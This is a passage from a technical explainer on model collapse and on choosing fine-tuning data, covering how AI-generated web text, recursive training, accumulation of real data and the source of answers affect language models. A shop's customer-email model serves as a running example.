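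*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) observes that successful systems typically keep generated text below 20% of the training mixture and check its quality. Its examples include fine-tuning as well as pretraining methods, so this describes cautious practice and is only weak evidence against the 30% figure.

### How much of the web AI has written

Developers who never generate text themselves still collect model-generated text from the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a detector called Open Pangram to check 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. The detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the pages, and on over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

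In samples from 2026, the detector flagged about one in ten .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even if nearly all of those were false positives, they are too few to explain the later rise.

The figure for recent pages is less certain than the overall one. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that these dated pages are not a random subset of the web. Pew cites a separate study of newly published sites, based on the Internet Archive, that found 35%.

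A crawl made today is therefore still mostly human writing, but its newest part contains much more AI text than the rest. The next generation of models will learn from that text and add more of their own.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Model collapse is the degradation that can follow when successive models train on earlier models' outputs. A simple example uses a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which is fully described by its mean and variance. Suppose the number of days before a shop's customers return a kettle follows such a curve with variance σ². The shop fits a curve to n real returns and discards the data. It then draws n simulated returns from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

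Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The variance it chooses is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small, with an expected value of (1 − 1/n)σ². Each round shrinks what the previous round left:

expected variance after t rounds = σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

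With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays at σ². But the variance still shrinks in a typical run, because sampling error multiplies it by a slightly different factor each round, and a rise followed by an equal percentage fall leaves it lower than before. For example, factors of 1.1 and 0.9 multiply to 0.99. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with growing variance keep the average at σ². Under maximum likelihood, the bias adds to this shrinkage, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

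*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a definition of collapse should describe what happens in a single run, because nobody trains a large model hundreds of times and averages the results.

The loss of variance affects extreme cases most. If the mean stays the same and 37% of the variance remains, the share of returns within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to 90%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

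Distinct kinds of text disappear in a similar way. Suppose one email in a thousand concerns customs charges, and a model that reproduces frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 emails to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions customs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a topic that makes up a tenth of emails, the chance is practically zero. If no email mentions customs, the next model has no examples of the topic to learn from, and no later model in the loop can recover it.

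Losing rare cases barely lowers a model's accuracy on an ordinary test. If the model fails on every customs question, its accuracy on last year's emails falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the shop starts selling abroad and customs questions become a tenth of its emails, the same failure lowers accuracy by up to 10 points. A distribution shift often makes a rare case common, so a model that can no longer handle rare cases is less robust than its ordinary accuracy suggests.

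### The founding experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output looks little like the original data and is often much less varied.

They attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. The main one is sampling error, as in the examples above, and it is the only one that larger samples reduce. The second may arise when a model can't represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The third may come from the training procedure.

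For language, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a continuation for every block of 64 tokens in the training set, used these continuations to fine-tune the next model, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles rose, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

The later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts. They also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about translations into 100 languages.

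These experiments are good evidence that narrowing and errors can appear within a few rounds, but their setup was unfavourable to generated text. The main condition discarded all the real text. Shumailov and colleagues also generated the continuations with beam search, which favours highly probable sequences and so leaves out unusual ones even when the model has learned them. Some of the narrowing may come from beam search rather than from training on generated text as such.

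### Replacing old data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that developers rarely throw away old data. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories, and each model generated a new collection of the same size. In one condition, the new stories replaced the old ones as training data. In the other, they were added to all the earlier stories, including the originals.

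Loss on held-out stories rose over the rounds when data was replaced. When it accumulated, loss stayed the same or fell. The accumulated sets were larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old data with equally large sets of purely generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which shows that keeping the originals mattered. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those originals, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

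They explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model estimates d coefficients from n examples whose answers contain noise of variance σ². Each model labels the next round's examples, with fresh noise. The expected errors after t rounds are

replacing: t × σ²d/(n − d − 1)

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × σ²d/(n − d − 1)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. When data is replaced, each round keeps all the earlier noise and adds its own. When data accumulates, round i contributes only 1/i of the training set, so its noise shifts the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. If the data is replaced with a generated set that grows each round, the error falls between these two cases, with 1/i in place of 1/i².

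| Rounds | Replacing | Replacing with ever larger sets | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the error after the first round. Accumulation prevents runaway error, but the last column shows that 99 rounds of generated data never improve on the first model and leave the error 63% higher.

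Results for other kinds of model were less reassuring. An image generator trained on photographs of faces still got worse as data accumulated, and it stopped drawing details such as glasses. Its error rose slowly, but the model was collapsing by the measure that matters for robustness, which is whether rare features survive. *Collapse or Thrive* (2025) compared three ways of using the data, including replacement, in Gaussian fitting, density estimation and language-model fine-tuning, and also concluded that developers can contain the problem.

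### The strong-collapse objection

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that mixing in real data isn't enough to prevent collapse. They warn in their summary that collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. They also study linear regression, but with a single round, a fixed share p of generated data and a total amount of data that grows without limit.

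In their result, the test error has the usual bias and variance terms plus an extra term. As the dataset grows, the usual terms shrink while the extra one approaches

p² × Δ

where Δ measures how far the rule behind the generated data lies from the real one. This is the squared bias from the example of the furniture retailer, where a share of the data was wrong by a fixed amount. It disappears only if the generated share shrinks to zero or the generated data is perfect.

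The formula also shows that the effect can be small. The remaining error is a quarter of what training on generated data alone would leave if half the data is generated, and one ten-thousandth if 1% is. "Collapse" here means that more data eventually stops helping, which can happen when the error is already too low to notice.

Dohmatob and colleagues also found that poor generated data harms larger models more than smaller ones. Their theory predicts that this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, though the poor data still harms such a model.

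*A Tale of Tails*, an earlier paper from the same group (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), described collapse as a change in scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's performance and its size or the amount of data. One change it found was the "un-learning" of skills.

Kang and colleagues see their results as evidence against the strongest of these predictions. They found no degradation from rephrased text, although the textbook mixtures behaved roughly as predicted. But the theorem assumes that the real training data comes from the same distribution as the test data, and Kang and colleagues trained on messy web pages while testing partly on other kinds of text. If rephrased pages correct some of the faults of raw ones, they can help without contradicting the theorem. The theorem is therefore most relevant to a developer whose real data already matches the target, as the shop's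 emails do.

### One name for eight problems

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025, *Position*) read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some define it as an increase in error, which may be any increase, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Others define it by changes in the generated data, which may lose variety, lose rare cases, blur distinct categories together or include things that never occur in reality. One concerns whether more data still helps. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so he is a party to the dispute, but readers can easily check the examples.

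Two teams disagreed about a graph in which an image generator's error had doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues called it evidence that accumulation avoids collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Whether the regression model collapses also depends on the definition of collapse. With accumulated data, its error rises by up to 64%. The model has collapsed if any increase in error counts, or if collapse means that further data no longer helps, but not if error has to grow without limit.

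Even the Gaussian example contains two separate failures. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the fitted curve's variance shrinks to zero and that its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows without limit because the mean drifts at random, and that shrinking variance alone could add only a limited amount. Correcting the drift might therefore not stop the shrinking variance from eliminating rare cases.

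Clearer definitions resolve part of the dispute, but people still disagree about what future training will look like. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that a small share of generated data can start a collapse and that recovery from one is nearly impossible. The second warning holds for a closed loop, where nothing can restore a lost case, but not for a developer who has kept the original data and can retrain from it.

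Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, but that the risk of losing rare cases is real. This seems the better reading of the evidence. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, no deployed AI system had collapsed by June 2026. But most developers would notice only a severe collapse, because early collapse hardly changes average scores.

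### How much fresh human data is enough

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new real data after the first round. The web does keep receiving new real data, but it is mixed with AI text that developers can't reliably identify. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed this case for Gaussian data in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. In each round, they add a new batch of real and generated samples to all the data collected so far, then train the next model on all of it without distinguishing real samples from generated ones.

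They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when the following sum is infinite:

Σ (real share of the batch) × (batch size ÷ total data so far)

Each term is the new real data from that round as a fraction of the whole collection. With batches of equal size, round t's batch makes up roughly 1/t of the collection. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any constant share of real data in each batch is enough, even 1%.

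The real share can fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share that shrinks like 1/ln t still gives an infinite sum, but one that shrinks like 1/√t gives a finite sum, and the error never disappears.

Convergence may be far too slow to be useful, however. With less than half of each batch generated, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, the same as with purely real data. Above one half, the required multiple is 2 raised to the power 1/(2r), where r is the real share:

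| Generated share of each batch | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | about 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |

By this measure the web still looks safe, since AI text makes up a little over a third of recent dated pages. The comparison is loose because language is not Gaussian and developers filter what they crawl, but it is a reason to watch whether the generated share of new text passes one half. Above one half, being able to recognise generated text becomes much more valuable. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, when 90% to 95% of each batch was generated, discarding the generated samples helped as much as having about 1,000 times more data.

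This result seems to contradict the strong collapse result, in which any constant share of generated data leaves a permanent error, but the two theories assume different generators. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the generated data has a fixed flaw. Turgeman and Tirer assume that each new generator is trained on the growing collection, so its flaws shrink as real data arrives. Turgeman and Tirer also assume that the model can represent the truth exactly.

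Real language models probably fall between these cases. They improve from one generation to the next, but they also have persistent biases that more data of the same kind will not average away. Turgeman and Tirer's own test with an image generator is consistent with this. Image quality improved at first whenever the training data included some real images, but when most of the images were generated, the improvement eventually stopped, which their theory does not predict.

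King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* reported an even more optimistic result in May 2026: Yasser Roudi and colleagues proved that a single data point from outside the loop prevents collapse. The proof covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian. Preventing total collapse is also a low standard, since one customs email among thousands of generated ones may keep a model from writing nonsense without teaching it to answer customs questions.

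Most of these theories describe one model learning from itself, but on the web many models learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A source is stable if it never retrains, as with a natural data source or a fixed model. They prove that a model collapses if any of its sources can't be traced back to stable data. In one of their examples, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also learns from a model that trains only on itself. A developer therefore needs to know which model wrote the text and where that model's own training data came from.

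### Memorised images and uneven skills

Collapse can also take forms that variance does not capture. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained image generators on small photographs, replacing the training set each round with the latest model's output. The first models produced new images, but after several rounds they could only copy images from their training sets. Starting with more images delayed the copying, while with only 1,024 the first model was already copying.

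They traced the change to falling entropy, a measure of how spread out the training images are. The images formed tight clusters, which are easy to memorise, while the overall range of images stayed fairly stable. Entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the models' originality score. Part of that correlation may arise simply because both measures use the distance between an image and its nearest neighbour. Still, choosing more varied training images slowed the copying and improved image quality, which supports their explanation.

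In language models, the damage can differ from skill to skill. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, studied models that repeatedly write their own fine-tuning questions. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on its accumulated synthetic data for school maths, it got better at problems about money, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra, where it was weak. A model that writes its own questions tends to write the kind it can already answer.

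Their remedy estimates which skills are weak, has the model write questions about those, and keeps questions on which its sampled answers disagree to a moderate degree. A stronger outside model then checks the answers. The averages below cover four reasoning tests:

| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.1 | 59.5 |
| Human-written data | 71.9 | 60.7 |
| Self-written questions, untargeted | 71.5 | 60.0 |
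| Self-written questions, aimed at weak skills | 72.9 | 61.5 |

The gains are small but similar for both models. Luo and colleagues used the same outside checker for every method, so the gains show the value of targeting rather than checking. The checker also adds knowledge that the model being trained may lack, so this is not a closed loop.

### Safeguards and warning signs

The shop would create a small loop of its own if it trained next year's model on this year's automatic replies. Its first safeguard is to keep the 20,000 original emails and the staff's replies where no later process can overwrite them. It should also label every new text with its author, whether a person or a particular version of a model, and record what that model was trained on. Labels are easy to add when a text is written, whereas detecting AI text afterwards is unreliable.

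Staff should keep answering a random sample of emails themselves. The share of human-written replies stays constant if they answer 10% of all emails, but shrinks if they answer a fixed 500 a year while the business grows. A random sample will contain few rare questions, so staff should answer extra emails on those topics and the shop should add them to the training set.

The settings used to generate training text also matter. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words, and low values give safe, repetitive text. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' replacement experiments, models deteriorated faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Xie and Hu warn of the same problem when the model is restricted to its few most likely words. High temperatures give more varied text but also more mistakes, so the shop has to check that text more carefully. Checking facts against the returns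 policy removes wrong answers, but it doesn't reveal missing content or other traits that a model may pick up from the one that generated its data.

Developers who can't separate human from generated text can change how they train the model. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models assign unusually high probability to text they generated themselves. Its method ignores tokens whose probability under the model is already above a threshold, such as 0.9, so training concentrates on less predictable text.

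They tested it over six stages in which the share of fresh human text fell from 100% to about 15% and each model rewrote all the earlier data. They measured perplexity, recall of facts, grammar and reasoning. By their measure, models tolerated 2.3 times as much generated data before collapsing. The evidence comes from small models, and the threshold must be chosen carefully. In a simulation with Gaussian data, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, but 0.80 could make the variance grow out of control.

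Several warning signs appear before average scores fall. Xie and Hu recommend tracking the entropy of a model's output, the number of distinct short word sequences and the probability of its most common words. The shop can have each new model answer the same 1,000 emails and count the distinct four-word sequences in its replies. A steady fall in this count from one version to the next suggests that the replies are becoming less varied, though deliberately making them shorter would also lower the count. The shop can also check how often a reply nearly copies one from the training set.

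The most direct sign is worse performance on rare cases, which an ordinary test set is too small to detect. In a random sample of 1,000 emails, the shop would expect only one about customs. It should collect at least 100 human-written emails on each rare topic that matters and score each topic separately. At 80% accuracy, 100 emails give a standard error of four percentage points, so the shop could detect a fall to 60% but not one to 77%.

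None of these test emails should come from a model. If some did, a model would score higher for resembling earlier models, and its score could rise even as it collapsed. The shop should also train a comparison model without generated text. If the model trained with generated text does no better than the comparison model on common topics and worse on rare ones, the shop should return to the last good dataset.

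## Who should write the answers for fine-tuning

The shop has a staff reply to each of its 20,000 emails and could fine-tune its small model on those. It could instead have the larger model write new replies, or have the small model answer the emails and then train it on its acceptable attempts. All three methods produce a fixed set of answers before training starts, unlike reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, which draw new samples as the model changes. In this section, "out-of-distribution" means unfamiliar to the model being trained.

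### Why familiar answers may teach better

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) found that answers written by language models were usually better training data for reasoning tasks than human answers. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on up to 1,000 questions from each of five datasets and varied who wrote the answers. On the trained task, GPT-4's answers gave better results than human ones in all ten comparisons, and Claude 3.5's did in nine.

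The extra reasoning that language models write out can't be the whole reason their answers make better training data, although that was the usual explanation. After training on longer, step-by-step answers that GPT-4 wrote to algebra problems, Mistral scored 23.9%, compared with 30.2% after training on GPT-4's ordinary answers.

Ren and colleagues proposed familiarity as the explanation instead. Before any training, both models assigned lower perplexity to answers from GPT-4 and Claude than to human answers. To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions by perplexity. Training on the lower-perplexity version gave better results in all 12 comparisons, though one difference was only 0.1 points. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% after training on answers with a perplexity of 2.1 and 23.1% after training on answers with a perplexity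 of 4.7. This is the strongest evidence for familiarity, because the paraphrases were meant to keep the content the same. But unusual paraphrases may also be clumsier or less accurate, so perplexity may not be the only difference.

One plausible reason is that fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in an answer. If the small model trains on "Rtn ok w/in 30d, lbl in acct", much of the training goes into learning the abbreviations. When the wording is familiar, most words are already likely, so training can concentrate on the returns policy.

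### Correcting a model's own answers

If familiarity matters, a model's own answers should be good training data once the mistakes are removed. Ren and colleagues had each model answer the training questions, then told GPT-4 to copy the correct parts and change the rest as little as possible. The table shows Mistral's accuracy after training on each source.

| Task | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Mistral's answers, minimally corrected |
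|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 43.4% | 59.7% | 56.2% |
| Algebra | 20.6% | 30.2% | 31.4% |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 68.0% | 72.2% | 69.9% |
| Python (MBPP) | 27.6% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Python (HumanEval) | 32.3% | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| Average | 38.4% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

Training on the corrected answers worked as well on average as training on GPT-4's own answers, even though the corrected answers were shorter and GPT-4 often failed to fix the errors. Llama 2 averaged 33.2% when trained on the corrected answers and 31.8% when trained on GPT-4's. Most of that difference comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems.

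More familiarity did not always help. Mistral's own corrected answers were more familiar to it than GPT-4's (a perplexity of 2.5 against 3.8), but training on them worked no better on average. Mistral also did just as well when trained on Llama 2's corrected answers, which had a perplexity of 3.5. A model learns little from an answer it would have written anyway, and *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) similarly argues that the best teacher answers are neither too close to the student's own output nor too far from it.

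GPT-4 still supplied the corrections, so this method needs a stronger model. A cheaper method has the small model rewrite human answers in its own style. Training Mistral on its own rewrites raised its school maths score from 43.4% to 51.0%, although only 74% of the rewrites kept the right answer and entered the training set. On algebra, only 24% did. The shop could have its small model expand the staff's abbreviations in the same way, but it would have to check that the rewrites kept the 30-day limit.

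### The trained task and other tasks

Who writes the answers can matter more for tasks outside the training set than for tasks in it. Mistral's school maths score fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after training on common-sense questions with human explanations, but rose to 46.2% when GPT-4 wrote the explanations.

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4o's written-out answers with human reference labels, which give only the correct option or phrase. Here are the results for Llama 3 after training on WinoGrande, which asks which of two options completes a sentence:

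| Test | Human labels | GPT-4o's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (trained task) | 76.6% | 69.5% | −7.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.6% | 77.5% | −0.1 |
| Algebra | 44.5% | 48.5% | +4.0 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 71.7% | 72.1% | +0.4 |
| Reading (SQuAD) | 22.6% | 30.5% | +7.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 16.2% | 23.8% | +7.6 |

Training on GPT-4o's answers instead of the labels lowered the score on the trained task by 7.1 points and raised the average on the other five tasks by 4.0 points. Across three models and four training tasks, training on the labels gave the higher score on the trained task in seven of 12 cases. Training on GPT-4o's answers gave the higher average on the other tasks in all 12, by 5.8 points overall.

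But this comparison tests more than familiarity, because bare labels also teach a model to answer without showing its working. That probably explains the most extreme result, in which Llama 3 scored 14.4% on school maths after training on DROP with bare labels and 77.6% after training on it with GPT-4o's answers.

Where people had written out their reasoning, training on human answers gave worse results than training on model-written ones, even on the trained task, at least for Mistral and Llama 3. For Qwen2.5, which is stronger at maths, training on GPT-4o's answers was better by at most 2.2 points and slightly worse on school maths. The benefit of model-written answers may therefore shrink as the models being trained improve, and the results for Mistral and Llama 2 are a poor guide to how large it is today.

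Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off with ordinary human replies, in a study closer to the shop's problem. In *Selective Self-Rehearsal*, they trained Mistral 7B to answer questions from a document, or to say so when the document didn't contain the answer. They had another language model judge Mistral's own answers, kept the acceptable ones as training data, and used human answers for the rest.

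In one example, a driver asks whether registering a car requires insurance. The human answer and Mistral's both say yes, but Mistral assigns a log probability of −2.4 to its own wording and −109.9 to the human wording, so it would produce its own wording about 9% of the time and the human wording roughly once in 10⁴⁸ attempts.

The model fine-tuned only on human answers correctly judged whether a question was answerable 86.0% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the model fine-tuned on the mixture. But its scores on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 16.7%, compared with 2.3% for the mixture. Human raters also scored 50 answers on a different question set, giving the model fine-tuned on human answers 1.83 out of 4, the mixture 2.78 and the model without fine-tuning 2.47.

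### Testing the explanation word by word

If surprising words in human answers cause the damage, not training the model to predict them should prevent it. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this by excluding from the training loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning the model had given it a probability below 40%. The model still read these tokens as context. The rule excluded 20% to 24% of tokens.

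Training Llama 3 8B on human solutions to Python problems lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7%. Excluding the tokens to which the model assigned low probability reduced the drop to 0.2%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised the scores by 3.1%. Excluding tokens took minutes of computing time, whereas generating and filtering the model's own solutions took almost 17 hours.

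This supports the familiarity explanation, but two other results weaken it. For Gemma 2 2B, ignoring a random quarter of the tokens reduced the performance loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%, and ignoring the least surprising quarter reduced it to 7.9%. Most of the protection therefore didn't depend on which tokens were ignored, although performance on the trained task fell unless the surprising ones were ignored. Training Llama 3 on all the tokens with a learning rate 200 times smaller also reduced the loss on other tasks, from 34.7% to 1.6%, so the original training settings seem to have been unusually harmful.

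The gains on the trained task are also hard to distinguish from noise. Llama 3 improved by 3.2% with the surprising tokens excluded, but a run with a reported weight change of zero improved by 2.2%.

If the small model predicts a 14-day returns period, the "30" in a staff reply is a surprising token, and the rule would exclude the fact that the shop wants to teach. Excluding surprising tokens makes most sense when the model can already produce the right content and needs only a small adjustment to the task.

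### When familiar answers are wrong

A model's own mistakes can also have low perplexity, so perplexity can't replace a check for correctness. Ren and colleagues let Mistral try each common-sense question up to five times and kept one answer that chose the correct option. Training on these answers gave 58.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human answers, because many of them had poor reasoning. Random guessing among five options is correct at least once in five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and this rises to 97% for a yes-or-no refund decision.

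Text with a wrong final answer can still be useful for training. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a larger model's solutions, all of which ended in the wrong answer. On competition maths, this sometimes worked better than training on correct human solutions, perhaps because many of the steps were sound. But that comparison uses each model's best test score during training, which inflates all the scores. On Countdown, however, a puzzle about reaching a target number, Gemma 2 2B scored 16% after training on wrong solutions and 36% after training on correct ones.

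Keeping only correct answers can lower accuracy by removing difficult questions. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 sampled solutions scored 50.0% on one maths contest and 53.3% on another, while a model trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The filter removed many long attempts at hard problems. It also removed more than half the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that wrong answers are better than correct ones to the same questions. Filtering mattered much less when most answers were correct. In 2025 experiments by Ren and colleagues, 4% to 18% of the maths answers were wrong, and removing or replacing them changed accuracy by less than 2 points in nearly every case.

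A wrong returns period repeated in thousands of replies is a bigger problem for the shop than clumsy reasoning. If a reply fails the check, the shop should replace it with a corrected or staff-written one. Dropping the emails whose replies fail would remove the hardest questions from the training set.

### How varied the answers should be

Answers from a single model also tend to resemble one another. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, generated seven datasets of increasing diversity for each of two tasks: answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They measured diversity as the share of five-word sequences that were distinct. More diverse data generally reduced the test loss, but models trained on it still did worse than models trained on the same amount of human data.

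The generated stories were more varied than the human ones but were less effective as training data, probably because they also differed in other ways, such as length. Variety helps only if it covers what customers write.

These results seem to contradict the finding that models learn better from model-written answers. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues scored how well a model predicts human-written text, which favours human training data, while Ren's two studies scored whether answers were correct. When human data was scarce, at about 2,200 question-answer pairs, adding generated pairs reduced the loss, and less diverse sets helped most. But the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once generated pairs made up 80% of the data. For story completion, adding generated data was harmful throughout.

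Mixing several good sources is another way to add variety. Ren and colleagues (2025) found that a mixture of the three best sources beat the best single source in six of nine comparisons with 1,000 examples each. Adding weaker sources could undo the benefit. On a tool-use test, Llama 3 scored 54.7% after training on 1,000 examples from the best source and 49.0% after training on 6,000 examples from all six.

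### Copying the style of a stronger model

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this approach on models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly shared online by users. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the training did not improve the models' scores and sometimes lowered them.

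Models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned to give confident, well-organised answers, and raters without the relevant expertise missed the errors. Training on more conversations didn't close the gap with ChatGPT, but starting from a larger model did. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on 6,000 generated factual questions, with ChatGPT's answers, brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type of question.

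Later results narrow the 2023 conclusion but do not overturn it. Chandra and colleagues cite LIMO and s1, in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to transfer complex reasoning. Imitation can therefore transfer ability when the answers include the reasoning steps and the student model already has most of the necessary knowledge. A few thousand examples are still a poor way to supply broad knowledge that the student lacks.

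Developers of the strongest proprietary models now usually hide the models' detailed reasoning. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept 5,000 answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 and generated new reasoning for them in the style of Qwen, the student's model family. Training the student with this reasoning instead of Fable 5's own raised its score from 64.6% to 68.3% on one coding test and from 52.4% to 59.5% on another.

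The result fits the familiarity explanation, but the evidence is weak. Wang trained each student only once, and the score of the one trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% during training, then rose to 64.6%. Reasoning and answers from a stronger Qwen model gave only 47.0% and 24.6%, so a familiar style from the same model family was clearly not enough. The paper also promotes a data service based on the method.

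### A procedure for choosing a source

The shop can start by collecting replies to the same 100 emails from each possible source. These could be the staff's original replies, the small model's rewrites of them, the larger model's replies, and the small model's own replies with minimal corrections. Before using the larger model, the shop should check that the provider lets customers train other models on its output.

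Next, staff should check each reply's reasons and dates against the returns policy, as well as its decision, since a guess will often get the decision right. They should record failures by topic, because a source that handles refunds well may have no information about the shop's customs charges.

The shop can then measure the perplexity of the correct replies under the small model before training. Ordinary perplexity can mislead, because repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model would rarely write it. Ren and colleagues (2025) correct for this by first showing the model one of its own answers to a different question as an example of style. On tasks where extra training data made a clear difference, their rankings of sources from 50 examples had an average correlation of only 0.42 with the true order. Perplexity is therefore useful for ruling out the worst sources but not for choosing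 the best one.

The shop should train a separate copy of the small model for each of the two or three remaining sources, using that source's replies to the same 1,000 emails. It should tune the learning rate for each source, because a rate that suits familiar replies may damage the model when the replies are unfamiliar. It should also repeat each run with several random seeds. Staff should then grade the models' replies to the held-out customer emails without knowing which model wrote them, and mark factual accuracy separately from tone.

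The shop should also test each copy, along with the untrained model, on tasks unrelated to the training emails, such as summarising a complaint, calculating a partial refund or following an unfamiliar instruction. If training on either of two sources works equally well for customer emails, the shop should choose the one that does less harm to performance on the other tasks. If training on staff replies gives better results on customer emails but worse results on the other tasks, the choice depends on how often the model will be used for such tasks. The shop can also try a mixture, keeping the small model's own replies where they pass the check and using staff replies where they fail.

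## Training on the model's own samples to limit forgetting

A model changes as it trains on a fixed set of answers, so even answers it wrote itself gradually become off-policy. Developers can instead have the model write new answers throughout training and use a reward or a teacher to improve them. Two influential papers from 2025 argued that this protects a model's earlier abilities, but in several 2026 experiments, other choices mattered as much or more. In this section, "out-of-distribution" means far from what the model being trained would write.

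### How errors build up in imitation

Suppose the shop's model processes a refund in ten steps, including finding the order, checking the date and issuing a label. The staff's records show only competent work. If the model opens the wrong order at step two, it is in a situation that never occurs in the records, so its training included no examples of how to recover.

If the model makes an error with probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly εT²/2 when εT is small. With a 1% chance of error per step, the model averages about 0.53 wrong steps in a ten-step task and 1.97 in a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. A model that recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2.

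Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that imitation errors can grow with the square of the length in this way. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among the classical analyses. In DAgger, a remedy from 2011, the learner acts, an expert says what to do in each situation the learner reached, and the learner adds these corrections to its training data.

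On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. (Developers can also train a model to continue from another model's partial reasoning.)

This is an argument about learning the new task well. It doesn't show that old abilities survive the training, which needs a separate explanation.

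### Forward and reverse KL

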